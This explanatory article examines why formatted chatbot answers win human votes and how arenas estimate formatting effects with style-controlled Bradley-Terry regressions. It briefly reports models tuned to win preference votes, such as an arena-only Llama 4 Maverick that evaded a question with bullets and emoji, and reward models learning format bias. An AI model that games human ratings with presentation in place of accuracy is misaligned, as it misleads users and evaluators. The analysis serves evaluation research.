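# How formatting shapes the perceived quality of chatbot answers

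## What formatting is and how chatbot answers are rated

Chatbots such as ChatGPT often format their answers with bold phrases, headings, tables and bulleted or numbered lists. People who compare answers tend to prefer formatted ones. Developers use these comparisons to train and rank models, so it matters why people have this preference. Good formatting can make an answer easier to use, but it can also make a weak answer look careful. Most of the evidence is correlational. It comes from votes on answers that differed in both content and layout, so even if answers with bold text win more often, the bold text may not be the reason.

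### Markdown and the formatting features

Chatbot answers are usually formatted in Markdown, which marks up plain text with ordinary keyboard characters. John Gruber developed it in 2004 with Aaron Swartz, drawing on existing email conventions, according to CommonMark, a project that maintains a precise specification of the format. Gruber wanted a marked-up document to be readable before any software converts it. Other people later extended his syntax to include tables, according to CommonMark.

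A language model writes a string of characters. To make a phrase bold, it puts two asterisks on either side, and the chat window hides the asterisks and displays the phrase in heavier type. This conversion is called rendering, and without it the reader sees the asterisks. The asterisks are part of a notation called Markdown, which some models use more than others. The data company Scale AI runs a chat application that renders Markdown, and the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) notes that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, did not use Markdown consistently.

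| Feature | How the model writes it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Two asterisks on each side of a phrase | Emphasis on the words that matter most |
| Heading | One to six number signs at the start of a line | Navigation in a long answer |
| Numbered list | A number and a full stop before each item | Steps in sequence |
| Bulleted list | A hyphen, asterisk or plus sign before each item | Parallel items whose order does not matter |
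| Table | Vertical bars between the cells | Comparison of several things on the same points |
| Code block | A line of three backticks before and after | Text to copy exactly, such as a command |
| Emoji | The emoji character itself, with no markup | Tone, or a visual marker |

Formatting can appear where it serves no purpose. Bold on every second phrase emphasises nothing, and a list can break up an argument whose sentences depend on one another. Researchers mostly just count formatting elements. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, searched each answer for the character patterns of headings, lists, bold text, code blocks and emoji, while Scale AI counted all the Markdown elements in an answer together. These counts measure how much formatting an answer has, but not whether the formatting suits it.

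### One answer in two layouts

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The answer could come as plain prose:

> Cooked rice keeps for four days in the fridge. Cool it within an hour of cooking. Put it in a sealed container. Reheat it until it is steaming hot all the way through.

Or it could come like this:

> #### Storing cooked rice
>
> Cooked rice keeps for **four days** in the fridge.
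>
> 1. Cool it within an hour of cooking.
> 2. Put it in a sealed container.
> 3. Reheat it until it is steaming hot all the way through.

(The figures are illustrative, not storage advice.) Apart from the heading, which names a subject the reader already has in mind, the two versions have the same wording. The bold type makes the number easy to find, and the list separates the steps. The heading does very little because a four-sentence answer is easy to follow without one. Zilinskas and colleagues call such cues signalling, a term from educational psychology. These cues highlight important material or make its organisation easier to see, without necessarily adding content.

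### How people and models judge answers

The simplest way to rate a chatbot's answer is to show it to a person and ask for a score, say from one to five. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window are a cruder version of this. Scores are easy to collect but hard to compare, because two people who think equally well of an answer may score it differently.

Researchers can also infer satisfaction from what users do next. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used a language model to check the user's next message for signs of pleasure or annoyance and label the exchange Good, Bad or Unknown. By July 2025, Good exchanges were more than four times as common as Bad ones. The measure doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so an exchange in which the user says thank you for a wrong storage time still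 counts as Good.

A vote between two answers avoids the problem of differing scales, because the voter only has to say which is better. Much of the evidence on formatting comes from arenas, which are public sites built around such votes. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, is typical. The user types a request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the user may continue the conversation for several turns before choosing a winner or declaring a tie. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote.

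Scale AI instead collects votes during ordinary use. Its application occasionally invites a user to compare two responses, one from the model the user was already talking to and one from another model. The user can decline, but only before seeing either response. A user who accepts votes for left, right, both good or both bad, and the conversation then continues from the winner.

Human judgements are slow to gather, so developers also use models to rate answers. A reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, adjusting it until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. The training data usually don't record why people preferred an answer, so the model can learn format bias, a preference for formatted answers beyond what their content or usefulness warrants.

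An AI judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to grade an answer or pick the better of two. It needs no special training on votes, and a developer can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions. It may not choose as a person would. Summing up earlier studies, Zilinskas and colleagues note that preferences can also depend on an answer's position, length and errors, and that the pattern differs between people, AI judges and reward models.

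These judgements are used in both training and leaderboards. Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and then learns to give good responses in post-training. For this second stage, developers can use examples of ideal answers, a grading model that teaches the chatbot to produce whatever scores well, or a function with access to the true answer. Once a model is finished, developers commonly test it on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, or enter it in votes against other models. Leaderboards based on votes typically use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins and losses into a strength score for each competitor, and some add style control, an adjustment for differences in length and formatting.

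### Perceived quality, accuracy and usefulness

Scores and votes measure perceived quality, which is how good a user judges an answer to be, whether or not it is accurate. An answer is accurate if its claims are true, and useful if it helps its reader do what they set out to do. These three qualities often go together, but the rice answer shows how easily an answer can have one without another.

If the correct limit were four days and the formatted version said **ten days**, the layout would work as well as before, but it would draw the reader's eye to a wrong number. Someone who asked because they did not know the limit would have no basis for marking the answer down. If they voted between this version and the correct one in plain prose, they might well pick the tidier one, and the arena would record an ordinary win. A careful voter might notice that the two answers disagree and look up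 the limit, but the voting procedure does not require it.

An accurate answer can also be less useful than it should be. Asked how long leftover rice keeps in the fridge, a chatbot might give the correct figure of four days somewhere under six headings, among paragraphs on bacteria, rice varieties and freezing. Every sentence could be true, and a voter might well reward the answer for being thorough, but the single line "four days" would be more useful to the person who asked, because they wouldn't have to search for the number.

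The original pair is harder to judge. Its two versions have identical content, so they are equally accurate, but one can still be more useful. If readers find the number faster in the formatted version, or skip fewer steps, they have a good reason to prefer it. A vote for the formatted version is therefore not, by itself, evidence of format bias. Detecting bias would require measuring separately how much each version helps readers, for example by testing whether they remember the right number a day later, and then estimating how much of the preference that help explains.

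Researchers disagree on how to describe what is left over. Scale AI treats formatting as superficial presentation that a ranking should remove to measure a model's underlying abilities. Zilinskas and colleagues are more cautious. They say that presentation may sway users independently of content, or that stronger models may produce clearer structure as part of a better answer. Even with 137,293 votes, they could not say how much each explanation contributes, because the two answers in an arena battle almost never have the same content. They call for an experiment that varies the presentation and holds the content fixed, as the rice pair does on a small scale.

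### Three kinds of request

How much room there is for these gaps may depend on what the user asked for. A program either runs or crashes, whereas bad advice about a career can look fine for years. Chatterji and colleagues offer a way to sort requests. They took a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, and a language model assigned one message from each to one of 24 categories, which they grouped into seven topics. Three of the topics matter most here:

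- Information-seeking ("Seeking Information" in the study) covers requests for specific facts, for products to buy and for recipes and cooking help. It made up 24% of use in mid-2025.
- Practical guidance covers how-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, and health, fitness and self-care. Its share was about 29%.
- Technical tasks ("Technical Help") cover programming, mathematical calculation and data analysis, and accounted for around 5%.

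A question is information-seeking if the answer should be the same for everyone, and practical guidance if the answer should depend on the user. In the study's example, the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are information, while a training plan for a particular runner is guidance. The rice question is therefore information-seeking, but it would become practical guidance if the user added that the rice had sat on the counter all afternoon and asked what to make for dinner. Writing, another 24% of use, falls outside all three groups because the user usually wants a text to send or edit rather than an answer to read.

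Newer figures come from the 26 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Signals data series. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) found from this data that practical guidance rose from 26.1% of consumer requests in July 2024 to 28.1% in September 2026, while technical tasks fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Information-seeking rose from 16.7% to 20.2%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

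In Signals, the information-seeking share rose from 18.3% in June 2025, the last month the study covers, to 20.2%. Comparing the 20.2% with the study's earlier 24% would wrongly suggest that people look things up less. Both sources use the same classifier instructions, and Search Engine Journal found no explanation in OpenAI's documentation for the difference between their figures.

The low technical share needs similar caution. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and warns that its figures therefore probably understate technical use. Many programmers still ask models for code using tools or accounts that the data doesn't cover.

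User satisfaction also differed between the groups. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, technical tasks had 2.7 Good exchanges for every Bad one, the lowest ratio of any topic except images and other media. The answers may have been worse, or users may catch a bad answer sooner when they see the code fail; the ratio is consistent with either explanation.

The people who vote on answers ask for a different mix of things than ChatGPT's users do. Coding made up 12.4% of the prompts that Scale AI collected, and reasoning problems another 4.0%. Its voters had a median age of 31, and 88.6% of them had a college degree. An overall figure for how much voters like formatting is an average over these requests and readers, so it might be different for other people with other requests.

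## Three views of why people prefer formatted answers

All sides agree that formatted answers tend to win votes. LMArena, the best-known arena, wrote in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that formatting and length play a significant role in perceived quality. The sides disagree about why voters prefer formatted answers. One group thinks a tidy layout fools voters, a second thinks voters are recognising a better answer, and a third thinks it depends on the request, the reader and what the reader can check.

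### Formatting as a superficial cue

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, grew out of a student group at Berkeley in 2023. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, attacked LMArena in a post circulating by January 2026, claiming that voters skim two answers for a couple of seconds and click the one they like.

Surge AI bases its argument on the effort it takes to check an answer. A voter can see bold headings and bullets at a glance, but has to look something up or do some arithmetic to check whether an answer is true. LMArena doesn't pay its voters, and nothing happens to one who picks a wrong answer. Surge AI argues that under these conditions, the easiest way for a developer to climb the ranking is with longer answers, heavier formatting and emoji, whether or not the content is right.

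LMArena co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos conceded part of this in a 2024 interview, Latent Space's *In the Arena*, when he said that people came to the site to use models for free. That gives them no particular reason to vote carefully, although it doesn't show that they vote carelessly. Surge AI offers no reading times to support its two-second figure. In a forum thread on the post, which jumploops started under the title *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, one commenter said they instead asked about niche subjects they knew well, so that mistakes would be easy to spot.

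Surge AI's most striking evidence is a handful of votes in which the wrong answer won. In one, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The losing answer got the difference right. In a later post, Surge AI describes a user who asked for the top five companies to work for. A dense bulleted list with rankings and salary figures, all of it false according to Surge AI, beat an accurate answer in plain prose. Another winning answer laid out a five-year plan, with a growth table, for turning $1,200 into $12 billion. It beat an answer that called the goal mathematically impossible.

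These cases show that well-formatted wrong answers can win, but not that they won because of their formatting. The investment plan also matched what the user hoped to hear, and the bulleted answer about employers gave definite rankings while the other answer included a caveat. Surge AI also chose the examples itself. Its only overall figure is that it disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. Two judges choosing between two answers at random would disagree about half the time, so if the sample is fair, the votes held no information about quality as Surge AI judged it. That is a much stronger claim than that voters are sometimes careless, but Surge AI doesn't explain how it drew the sample or report how often the more heavily formatted answer won.

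Even careful voters may choose by length and layout when they can't separate two answers on content. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke describes asking LMArena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India. He got two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and he could not tell which was better. Such comparisons may become more common as models improve, and Goedecke thinks people give length and layout too much weight.

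Both critics point to Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta entered a special version in the arena, and it came second. The ordinary version that replaced it came 32nd, according to Goedecke. LMArena said at the time that the special version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a user asked it for the time, according to Surge AI, it avoided the question and produced bullets, bold text and emoji. It was also long-winded and chatty, so formatting alone may not explain the 30-place gap.

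Surge AI has a commercial interest in this dispute. *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (Vinn and Hu, 2025), a Reuters report, says the company took in over $1 billion in revenue the year before, with Google and OpenAI among its clients. Surge sells paid human judgement, and it criticises LMArena for using unpaid, unvetted judges. It has since launched a rival leaderboard, Antidote, on which experts grade answers in their own fields. The two cake pans still differ in size, but Surge's commercial interest is a reason for someone else to check the 500 votes.

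### Structure as part of a good answer

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook about training models on people's judgements of their answers, Lambert responds to critics who dismissed this training as "just style transfer". He argues that style is "intertwined with what the information is", and that people value a good retelling of familiar material enough to make it a bestseller.

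A table shows what he might mean. Suppose someone wants to compare three phone contracts on price, data allowance and length. In prose, the reader has to pick out nine facts and sort them. A table presents them already sorted, and an empty cell reveals a missing fact that the reader could easily overlook in a smooth paragraph. As with the rice answer, a voter who prefers the table for that reason isn't making a mistake.

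Lambert illustrates his view with two answers from Tülu 3, a family of open models, to the question of what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. A version without preference training answered in four paragraphs of prose. After preference training, the model gave five numbered points with bold labels, followed by lists of applications and challenges. Lambert considers the information similar. Someone who wanted only the challenges would find them sooner in the second answer, but would also have more text to get past. Lambert doesn't test whether readers learned more from either answer.

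Research on software explanations offers somewhat better evidence. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) kept the content the same and still found meaningful differences in how users judged the explanations, so content can't account for those differences. Users consistently favoured explanations that addressed their need, went in steps, and were concise and easy to read. But these judgments are ratings, so they could reflect ease of use or just a pleasant impression. The preference for concise explanations also fits poorly with Surge AI's view that people reward sheer length.

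Some researchers measure clarity by counting formatting elements, which assumes that structure makes answers clearer and so can't show that it does. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) used the total number of headings, bullets, numbered points and bold phrases in ChatGPT's responses to represent readability and clarity. The average was about 22 per response, nearly half of them bold phrases. In one conversation the average reached 104, which would make those responses almost five times as clear as typical ones, although a reader might well find them harder to follow.

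If structure is part of quality, taking it out of a model's score is a mistake. Suppose stronger models tend to put steps in the right order and number them, while weaker ones run them together, and voters prefer the numbered version. A statistical adjustment that treats numbering as decoration then removes some of the credit the stronger models earned by getting the order right. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who introduced LMArena's style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), admit a version of this problem for length. Step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and their method can't measure how much of the longer answer's advantage comes from the reasoning.

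LMArena's founders don't fully share Lambert's view. Li and colleagues write that voters care about "not just what you say, but how you say it", but they also built the tool that tries to separate the two. In Latent Space's interview, Angelopoulos agreed that humans are biased but said it wasn't clear whether this was good or bad. He said that making style control the default would mean introducing his team's opinion. LMArena has also called it "a positive thing" when its testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. If a leaderboard is meant to measure what people like, it should count their liking for bullets, even if bullets help nobody.

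Lambert, by contrast, thinks good style helps, but he says many developers pushed their models much too far toward "chattiness", his term for long answers, heavy Markdown, emoji and bulleted lists. He attributes the high arena scores of Meta's earlier Llama 3 models to a more fun personality, and describes them as more succinct and clever than their contemporaries. So on his account, voters can like a style that doesn't involve more formatting.

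### A signal whose worth depends on the task and the reader

Goedecke also writes that for most of 2024, people widely regarded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models as the best available, yet the models struggled in the voting on LMArena. His explanation is that someone who compares answers for the sake of comparing them can fall for style, whereas someone debugging a program ends up using whichever model gets the bug fixed fastest.

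On this view, layout is one piece of evidence about an answer, and it matters most when the reader has little other evidence. One of Surge AI's examples from Antidote illustrates this view better than Surge AI's own. A user who worked in Latham, in upstate New York, asked where to move. One model produced a tidy list of five towns with five restaurants in each. The rater lived in the area and found that most of the restaurants didn't exist. A newcomer reading the same list would have had no local knowledge to check it against.

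The reader's purpose also matters. A commenter in jumploops's thread pointed out that LMArena asks voters to decide which answer best fits their needs. Someone who wants entertainment may not need accuracy. A beginner may want headings and numbered steps, while an expert with the same question may want one line. *Writing Better Software Explanations* offers some support for this view, because users valued some properties of an explanation in every setting but others only in certain settings.

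Zilinskas and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that visible cues may matter most when voters have little other evidence about the two models. They take no position on how much of the preference is bias, so they don't hold any of the three views.

AI developers often act as if formatting should depend on the situation. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the standing instructions that the company gives its Claude models, call for "the minimum formatting appropriate" to make a response clear and readable. Breunig (2026), in *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*, compares two versions of these instructions, the older of which allows lists only when the user asks for them or the content is multifaceted enough. OpenAI names bullet points, code snippets and voice conversation as different ways to deliver an answer, and aims for clarity and usability in each. At least some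 of this is common sense, since bullets are no use in a spoken reply. The instructions are evidence of what developers intend, but they don't establish whether readers benefit.

Goedecke's explanation isn't the only possible one, since people who praised Claude may have asked for different things than arena voters did, or may have been different people. An appeal to context also risks explaining any result after the fact. If voters favour bold text in recipes, that could be because it helps them cook, and if they favour it in legal answers, that could be because they can't check the law. The view is testable only if its holders specify in advance which tasks and readers should show a stronger preference.

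### Where the views part

The writers above mostly don't state predictions, but their arguments imply different answers to five questions.

| Question | If formatting is a superficial cue | If structure is part of quality | If its worth depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is the link with votes? | Strong, even between answers of equal quality | Strong, but mostly because better answers have better structure | Varied, and weaker when voters have other evidence |
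| Does it vary by task? | Not much, because hurried voters skim everything | Yes, with how much structure the content needs | Yes, and it is strongest where readers can't check the result |
| Does formatting help readers? | Rarely, and it makes errors easier to miss | Yes, they find and understand more | Yes, when it suits the task and the reader |
| Does training amplify it? | Yes, and answers get prettier without getting more accurate | Yes, mostly as a real improvement, though developers can overdo it | Yes, and layouts spread to requests they don't suit |
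| Does correcting scores improve matters? | Yes, if voters also respond to content | No, because it removes real quality | For some tasks, but one adjustment won't fit all of them |

To tell the three views apart, researchers would need to test whether readers do better with a formatted version of the same content and whether they still catch its mistakes. The strength of the link between formatting and preference won't settle the dispute, because all three views allow for a strong one. The finding that chatbots use more formatting after training on votes won't settle it either. Differences between tasks are harder to interpret. Instructions for assembling a bookcase have an obvious sequence, so one view predicts a strong preference for numbered steps. Another predicts a weaker preference, because the builder soon discovers a wrong step. For legal advice, which a layperson can't easily check,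 both views could predict a strong preference for formatting.

Even those who regard formatting as superficial disagree about whether to correct rankings for it. Scale AI does, while Surge AI calls such corrections alchemy. If voters decide in two seconds without reading the answers, they aren't judging accuracy, so removing the effect of formatting from their votes can't recover such a judgement.

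## How strongly formatting is linked to ratings

All three views imply that formatted answers will win more often than plain ones, but counting wins isn't enough to measure the difference. If the chatbot that uses the most bold text also gives the best answers, its wins will make bold text look good even if no voter noticed it. Researchers therefore estimate each chatbot's strength and the link between formatting and wins at the same time, though the results are still correlations.

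### From votes to a coefficient

The Bradley-Terry model gives every chatbot a positive number, *s*, for its strength. When chatbot A meets chatbot B, A's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

A chatbot of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three battles out of four. Its win odds are then 3 to 1, which is just the ratio of the two strengths. Statisticians prefer to work with the logarithm of strength, β, because ratios then become differences:

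$$\log(\text{win odds}) = \beta_A - \beta_B$$

A computer finds the strengths by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every β changes no prediction, so each leaderboard's creators can choose their own reference point. Zilinskas and colleagues set the average rating to 1000, while Scale AI sets Llama 4 Maverick's rating to 1000.

This formula gives two equally strong chatbots even chances in every battle, even when one has filled its answer with bold text and the other has used none. Style control adds a term for each measured feature:

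$$\log(\text{win odds}) = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_{\text{bold}}\,\Delta_{\text{bold}} + \gamma_{\text{lists}}\,\Delta_{\text{lists}} + \dots$$

Here Δ is the difference in the feature between the two answers in that battle, in standard deviations, so a Δ of 1 is a fairly typical gap. The coefficient γ measures how strongly the feature is linked with winning, and is estimated from the same votes as the β values.

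Suppose γ for bold is 0.174. If A's answer is one standard deviation ahead on bold, A's log odds of winning are 0.174 higher than if both answers had equal amounts. This multiplies A's odds by e^0.174, or 1.19, a 19% increase. A's chance of winning rises by much less than 19 percentage points. If the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, it goes from 50% to 1.19 / 2.19, or 54.3%. If A already had an 80% chance, it goes to 82.6%.

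Every chatbot has its own strength, β, so when one always uses a lot of bold and usually wins, its wins mainly raise its β rather than the coefficient for bold. That coefficient depends on how two chatbots' results against each other change when the gap in bold between their answers is larger or smaller than usual. In the fullest analysis by Zilinskas and colleagues, including the chatbots' strengths reduced the estimate for bold from +29.1% to +11.0%.

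Even so, some confounding remains. A chatbot may use more bold on subjects it handles well, where its answers make definite points. The answers with more bold would then also be the better ones, and no value of β could correct for this, because β is the same in every battle.

### The Compar:IA estimates

Zilinskas and colleagues applied this method to 137,113 French votes on answers from 116 models. They left out ties and counted only the text on the screen when the user voted. They fitted each formatting feature alone and then all five together. Finally, they added answer length and several measures of language, such as readability and variety of vocabulary. Some answers lacked one of these measurements, so the last step used 127,092 votes.

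| Difference in win odds per standard deviation | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well (smaller sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

Bold has the strongest link of the five in every column, though its estimate drops to +11.0% in the last one. The change of sample doesn't explain the drop, because the estimate on the same 127,092 votes was +20.4% when only formatting features were included. The 95% interval around the +11.0% estimate runs from 8.8% to 13.6%. The true uncertainty may be wider, since the data don't identify users and the calculation treats each vote as independent, even if one person cast hundreds of them.

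None of these effects is large for a single battle. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all five features would have 44% higher odds of winning by the middle column's estimates, raising its chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 59%. The last column's estimates would raise it to about 56%. Multiplying the estimates assumes that the features don't reinforce one another, and Zilinskas and colleagues found no reliable sign that they do when they tested all ten pairs. The estimates are averages over tasks, subjects and conversation lengths, and the link between bold and winning varies across them.

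A standard deviation doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bold phrases. The closest guide to its size comes from a different arena, LMArena. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary economics paper, Caoui (2025) counted an average of 18 bold passages per LMArena answer in mid-2025, with a standard deviation of 32. If French answers vary by a similar amount, one standard deviation is probably dozens of bold phrases. In that case, we can infer little from the estimates about whether two or three well-placed ones would matter.

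### Why the estimates shrink

When two features of an answer tend to appear together, the estimate for one depends on whether the analysis includes the other. Suppose, for illustration, that bold and length each have a coefficient of 0.10 and that their differences correlate at 0.6. An analysis of bold alone would give a coefficient of about 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.16, because answers with more bold are usually longer, so the estimate for bold includes part of the link between length and winning. This sum is exact in ordinary linear regression and approximate for votes. For the same votes, bold would be linked to 17% higher odds of winning when fitted alone and 11% higher odds when length is included.

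The estimated effect of lists nearly disappears because lists tend to occur together with length and bold text. The Compar:IA feature counts list items, and a longer answer has room for more of them. Chatbots also often start each item with a bold label, as in Lambert's example from Tülu 3. The answer with more list items therefore usually has more words and more bold text too. To separate the effect of lists, the regression has to rely on the less common battles in which one answer has more items but not more bold or more words. This also makes the estimates for lists unstable. A formatting-only analysis restricted to the lowest-rated models gave +13.8%, while the figure among the highest-rated models was −5.4%.

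Voters may care about lists even though the estimate is only +1.7%. If they like numbered points with bold labels and a sentence of explanation under each, most of that preference can be attributed to bold and length in the regression. The +16.8% from fitting lists alone has the opposite problem, since it includes the effects of everything that usually accompanies lists. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading either kind of estimate as the feature's own contribution.

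The smaller numbers aren't necessarily the better ones. Adding length to the regression makes sense if length is a rival explanation for the votes, but not if longer answers win because they are better. The +27.0% for bold helps predict which of two answers will win if we know only how much bold each contains. The +11.0% is closer to a comparison of answers that are alike in the other measured ways. Neither figure can be used to predict the effect of adding bold to an existing answer.

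In the full analysis, variety of vocabulary has a link of +16.8% with ratings, which is stronger than the link for bold text. Variety is measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. Readers can't see it at a glance as they can bold text, so the link fits poorly with the idea that voters only skim. But the measure may also pick up precise technical terms, so the link could partly reflect better content.

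### Length dominates in LMArena's votes

LMArena's own estimates look very different. LMSYS's copy of *Does style matter?*, the 2024 post in which Li and colleagues introduced style control, gives coefficients for several versions of the regression. LMArena repeated the analysis in April 2025 with emoji and emotional tone added.

| LMArena coefficient (γ) | 2024, formatting only | 2024, with length | 2025, with length, emoji and tone |
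|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | not included | not included | −0.004 |

In 2024, the coefficient for length was eight times as large as the one for lists. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 28% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%. For bold text, the same increase was associated with about 2% higher odds. Li and colleagues call the formatting effects "second order".

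In the 2024 figures, the coefficient for lists fell by nearly three-quarters and the one for bold by about two-thirds when Li and colleagues added length to the regression, so length can account for most of the link between formatting and votes on LMArena. Adding formatting to a regression that already included length lowered the coefficient for length only from 0.267 to 0.249, so formatting can account for very little of the link between length and votes.

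It would be tempting to set Compar:IA's +19% for bold beside LMArena's 2% and conclude that French voters care ten times as much about bold text. The two arenas define a difference in different ways. Zilinskas and colleagues take the raw gap, A minus B, and convert that into standard deviations. LMArena first divides the gap by the total for both answers:

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

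Li and colleagues chose this scale so that a 20-token answer and a 40-token answer would count as very different in length, and a 500-token answer and a 520-token answer as nearly the same. (A token is a word or part of a word.) On Compar:IA's scale, both differences are 20 tokens.

The choice matters even more for bold. LMArena's fraction is 1, its maximum, when one answer has a single bold phrase and the other has none, but only 0.5 when one has 30 and the other has 10. On Compar:IA's scale, the second gap is twenty times the first. A difference of one standard deviation therefore corresponds to different pairs of answers in the two studies, and no conversion factor can turn one study's coefficient into the other's.

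The scale may also help explain why length looks so much weaker on Compar:IA, at +8.3% in the full analysis. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the link with extra length was +44.6% among answers shorter than the median but only +6.3% among longer ones. If an extra paragraph matters less in a longer answer, a proportional scale will capture the pattern better than a raw token count. Their language measures also overlap with length. One of them, the share of distinct words in an answer, falls automatically as the answer grows and words recur. Length had the largest coefficient in the Compar:IA regression until these measures were added, so the two arenas' results for length are closer than they appear in the final results.

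In a personal blog post, Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 battles from a 2025 LMArena release using 11 features of length, layout and tone. Liu's regression used no information about what the answers said, but it ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was by far the best predictor, followed by bold and paragraph structure. Bullets had a slightly negative coefficient.

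For models with nearly equal win rates, Liu's figure dropped to 58.5%, still higher than the 53% from knowing which models were competing. But two models with the same overall record can still give a good answer and a poor one to the same question, and the good one may also be better formatted, so Liu goes too far in concluding that formatting decides battles between equally capable models. The post is also a weaker source than the arenas' own analyses, though its result for length agrees with LMArena's.

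### Votes during ordinary use

Arena visitors might pay unusual attention to how answers look. Scale AI's Showdown is a partial check on this, because its votes come from ordinary use and about 60% of its participants had voted three times or fewer. Scale AI also controlled for whether a model was already part of the conversation, in case users favored the model they had been using.

In Showdown's September 2025 results, as in the arenas', users preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers. Scale AI doesn't publish the coefficients, so the results support the direction of the link but not its size. It does report that answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These win rates aren't adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how they formatted them.

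Showdown also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take the delay as a sign of careful thought, but adds that something unmeasured could be responsible. A coefficient for formatting comes from the same regression, so an unmeasured factor could explain it too. It seems more believable only because people have more obvious reasons to like a tidy answer than a slow one.

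### Ratings and stated priorities

A vote records which answer won but not by how much. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) instead reanalyses scores from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people from 35 countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, which gave 29,347 rated answers. The paper compares answers to the same prompt from the same rater, so a generous rater or an easy question can't distort the result. It also adjusts for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

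An answer that was one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the prompt, which Chen and colleagues measured with software that estimates how close two texts are in meaning, came second at 3.69 points. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and the language of refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by 2.14. The best and worst scores for a single prompt typically differed by 52 points, so the roughly two points for formatting are a small part of the difference between answers.

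PRISM's models wrote much shorter answers than today's models do, with a median of 57 words against 691 tokens on Compar:IA. This may partly explain why length mattered so much, since a 57-word answer can easily leave out something the reader wanted. Chen and colleagues also measured length on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 50 words to 100 counts the same as going from 500 to 1,000. Like LMArena's fraction, this scale measures proportional differences, and on both measures length is linked to ratings much more strongly than formatting is.

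Before their conversations, the participants rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. Helpfulness and relevance averaged 89.6 out of 100, and being factual and informative averaged 88.7. The survey didn't ask about length or formatting. Yet length and formatting, together with refusals, positive sentiment and praise for the user, explained at least as much of the variation in scores as seven measures designed to match the qualities in the survey.

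That could mean that people don't know what they want, or aren't honest about it. In a planned test by Chen and colleagues, people who ranked a quality higher among their priorities gave only 0.09 points more weight to its measure in the text, which is indistinguishable from zero. This seems to support that explanation, but most of the measures were poor. The one for factual content counted numbers and capitalised words, and it hardly matched what participants judged to be factual.

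The mismatch shrank when the researchers replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of each model. People who ranked a quality highly tended to give better scores to models that others had found strong on that quality, with an average effect of 0.85 points. This comparison wasn't in the original plan, so it needs to be repeated on new data. If the result holds, people do reward the qualities they say they value, as they perceive those qualities.

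Formatting may affect ratings through those perceptions. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and answers with more lists and headings as more helpful, though both links were weak. Someone who wants a helpful answer could therefore rate an answer with a list more highly without caring about lists themselves. But participants judged these qualities after the conversation had ended, and only for the answer they had scored highest, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

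Participants' concrete requests were a better guide to their scores, at least for length. Participants who asked for shorter answers in comments on other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. For formatting, which 12% of participants mentioned at some point, the corresponding link was positive but too uncertain to rely on. Asking "do you want bullet points?" may therefore reveal more than asking how much someone values clarity, but PRISM didn't include such a question.

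### Tables and other features that studies measure poorly

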